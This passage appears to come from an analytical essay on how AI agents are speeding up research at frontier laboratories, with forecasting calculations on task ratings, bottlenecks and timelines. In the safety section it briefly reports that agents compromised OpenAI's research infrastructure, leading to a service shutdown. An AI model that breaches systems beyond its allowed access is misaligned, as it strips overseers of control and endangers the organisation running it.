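In the wider labor market, AI use lagged far behind what the technology could do. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use rose from a modest level to $2,400 a day in about ten months. The reasons for slow adoption elsewhere mostly don't apply to a laboratory. Its work is on computers, its engineers can connect agents to whatever systems they need, and it pays less for its own models than outside customers do. A few companies also do most of the frontier research, so a handful of decisions can change how the whole field works, while thousands of hotels and hospitals each have to make their own.

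The small number of employers also makes frontier AI research harder to forecast, because a security incident at one company can interrupt a significant part of it. In customer service, an incident at one company hardly affects total employment.

A laboratory also has more ideas than it can test, whereas a firm whose customer service gets faster may run out of complaints to resolve. The laboratory therefore has good reason to keep its researchers and do more research with them. This means the modest job losses of the past decade don't imply a modest speed-up in AI research, and steady headcount at OpenAI wouldn't be evidence that agents achieve little.

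Past exposure estimates are more relevant to the next step, which is whether use leads to results. In Denmark, workers felt more productive with chatbots, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on their pay or hours. A laboratory's output could likewise rise much less than its activity, because computing power and judgement still limit output. Checking results may become a limit too. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Errors in AI research can be much harder to find, since there is usually no proof to check.

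The Danish study could compare workplaces with and without chatbots, but every frontier laboratory uses agents, so METR had to compare Anthropic with its own past. That comparison could credit AI with progress that came from more chips or better data, the same kind of mistake that made Frey and Osborne look right about telemarketers. A laboratory could create a comparison group by giving randomly chosen teams fewer agents for a few months. The laboratory would probably resist, given how much OpenAI's researchers say they would give up to keep their agents.

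Safety measures are another limit with little precedent in the employment record. After discovering on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. On August 7, it restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2 percent for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

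The August restrictions therefore moved computing power more than they reduced it. Progress may still have slowed, because researchers may learn less about the next model from experiments on an older one. Longer or wider restrictions would have a larger effect. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic expects its measurements to change if laboratories coordinate to slow down.

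### Revising a rating, a bottleneck and a date

Suppose that in July a forecaster expected agents to complete 60 of every 100 monitoring tasks and 45 of every 100 tasks that involve writing serving code. OpenAI's estimates are 79 and 25. The forecaster shouldn't just adopt them, because researchers chose which tasks to delegate and OpenAI judged the results itself. To allow for this, the forecaster could treat the July ratings as worth 20 trials and OpenAI's estimates as worth 40, however many sessions OpenAI recorded. The new rating for monitoring is (20 × 60 + 40 × 79) / 60, or about 73. The same calculation lowers the rating for serving code to about 32. A single correction to all "engineering" tasks would have moved both ratings in the same direction, when one should rise and the other should fall.

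One bottleneck claim in the previous section is that senior researchers' choices will yield at least twice as many improvements as agents' choices through 2027. A forecaster who gave this claim a 70 percent chance would lower it to 44 percent if the *TasteVal* result is three times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. The failures in the other tests count slightly in the claim's favor. If they are one and a half times as likely when it is true, the chance rises to 54 percent. These weights are a matter of opinion, but writing them down lets readers see which test changes the estimate most.

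The evidence that AI can choose experiments within a well-defined question is now fairly strong, but the evidence that it can tell when to abandon a project is weak. A forecaster could therefore stop treating experiment selection as a human bottleneck while still treating judgement about whole projects as one.

Better choices would also ease the shortage of computing power. In the earlier example with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, making labor 6.3 times as productive raised research output by a factor of only 1.7. If better choices also made each chip yield 2.3 times as much, as in *TasteVal*, output would rise by a factor of 1 / (0.5/6.3 + 0.5/2.3), or about 3.4. The gain might be smaller in practice because a laboratory's senior researchers may choose better than recruited experts.

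A revised date depends on how much of the measured improvement is real. Suppose the target is for OpenAI's agents to complete 80 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The rate rose by 23 points in the seven months from March to October. At that pace, the remaining 34 points would take just over ten months, until August 2027. If half of the rise came from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, and only the other half continues, the date moves to July 2028. Progress could also slow as only the hardest tasks remain.

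For a forecast based on METR's time horizons, the choice of test matters more than errors in measuring how long tasks take people. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 2.3-fold timing error that ErnestScribbler considered moves the forecast date by just over four months. The 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark tasks and OpenAI's own tasks moves it by five doublings, or about 18 months.

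A forecaster can also revise too far. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks in METR's test at least once, and agents elsewhere had built a web browser and a compiler. Cotra therefore raised her January forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100. METR's November update put the leading models at about a work week, or 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, and the year isn't quite over, but this result is closer to the upper end of her first forecast than to her revision.
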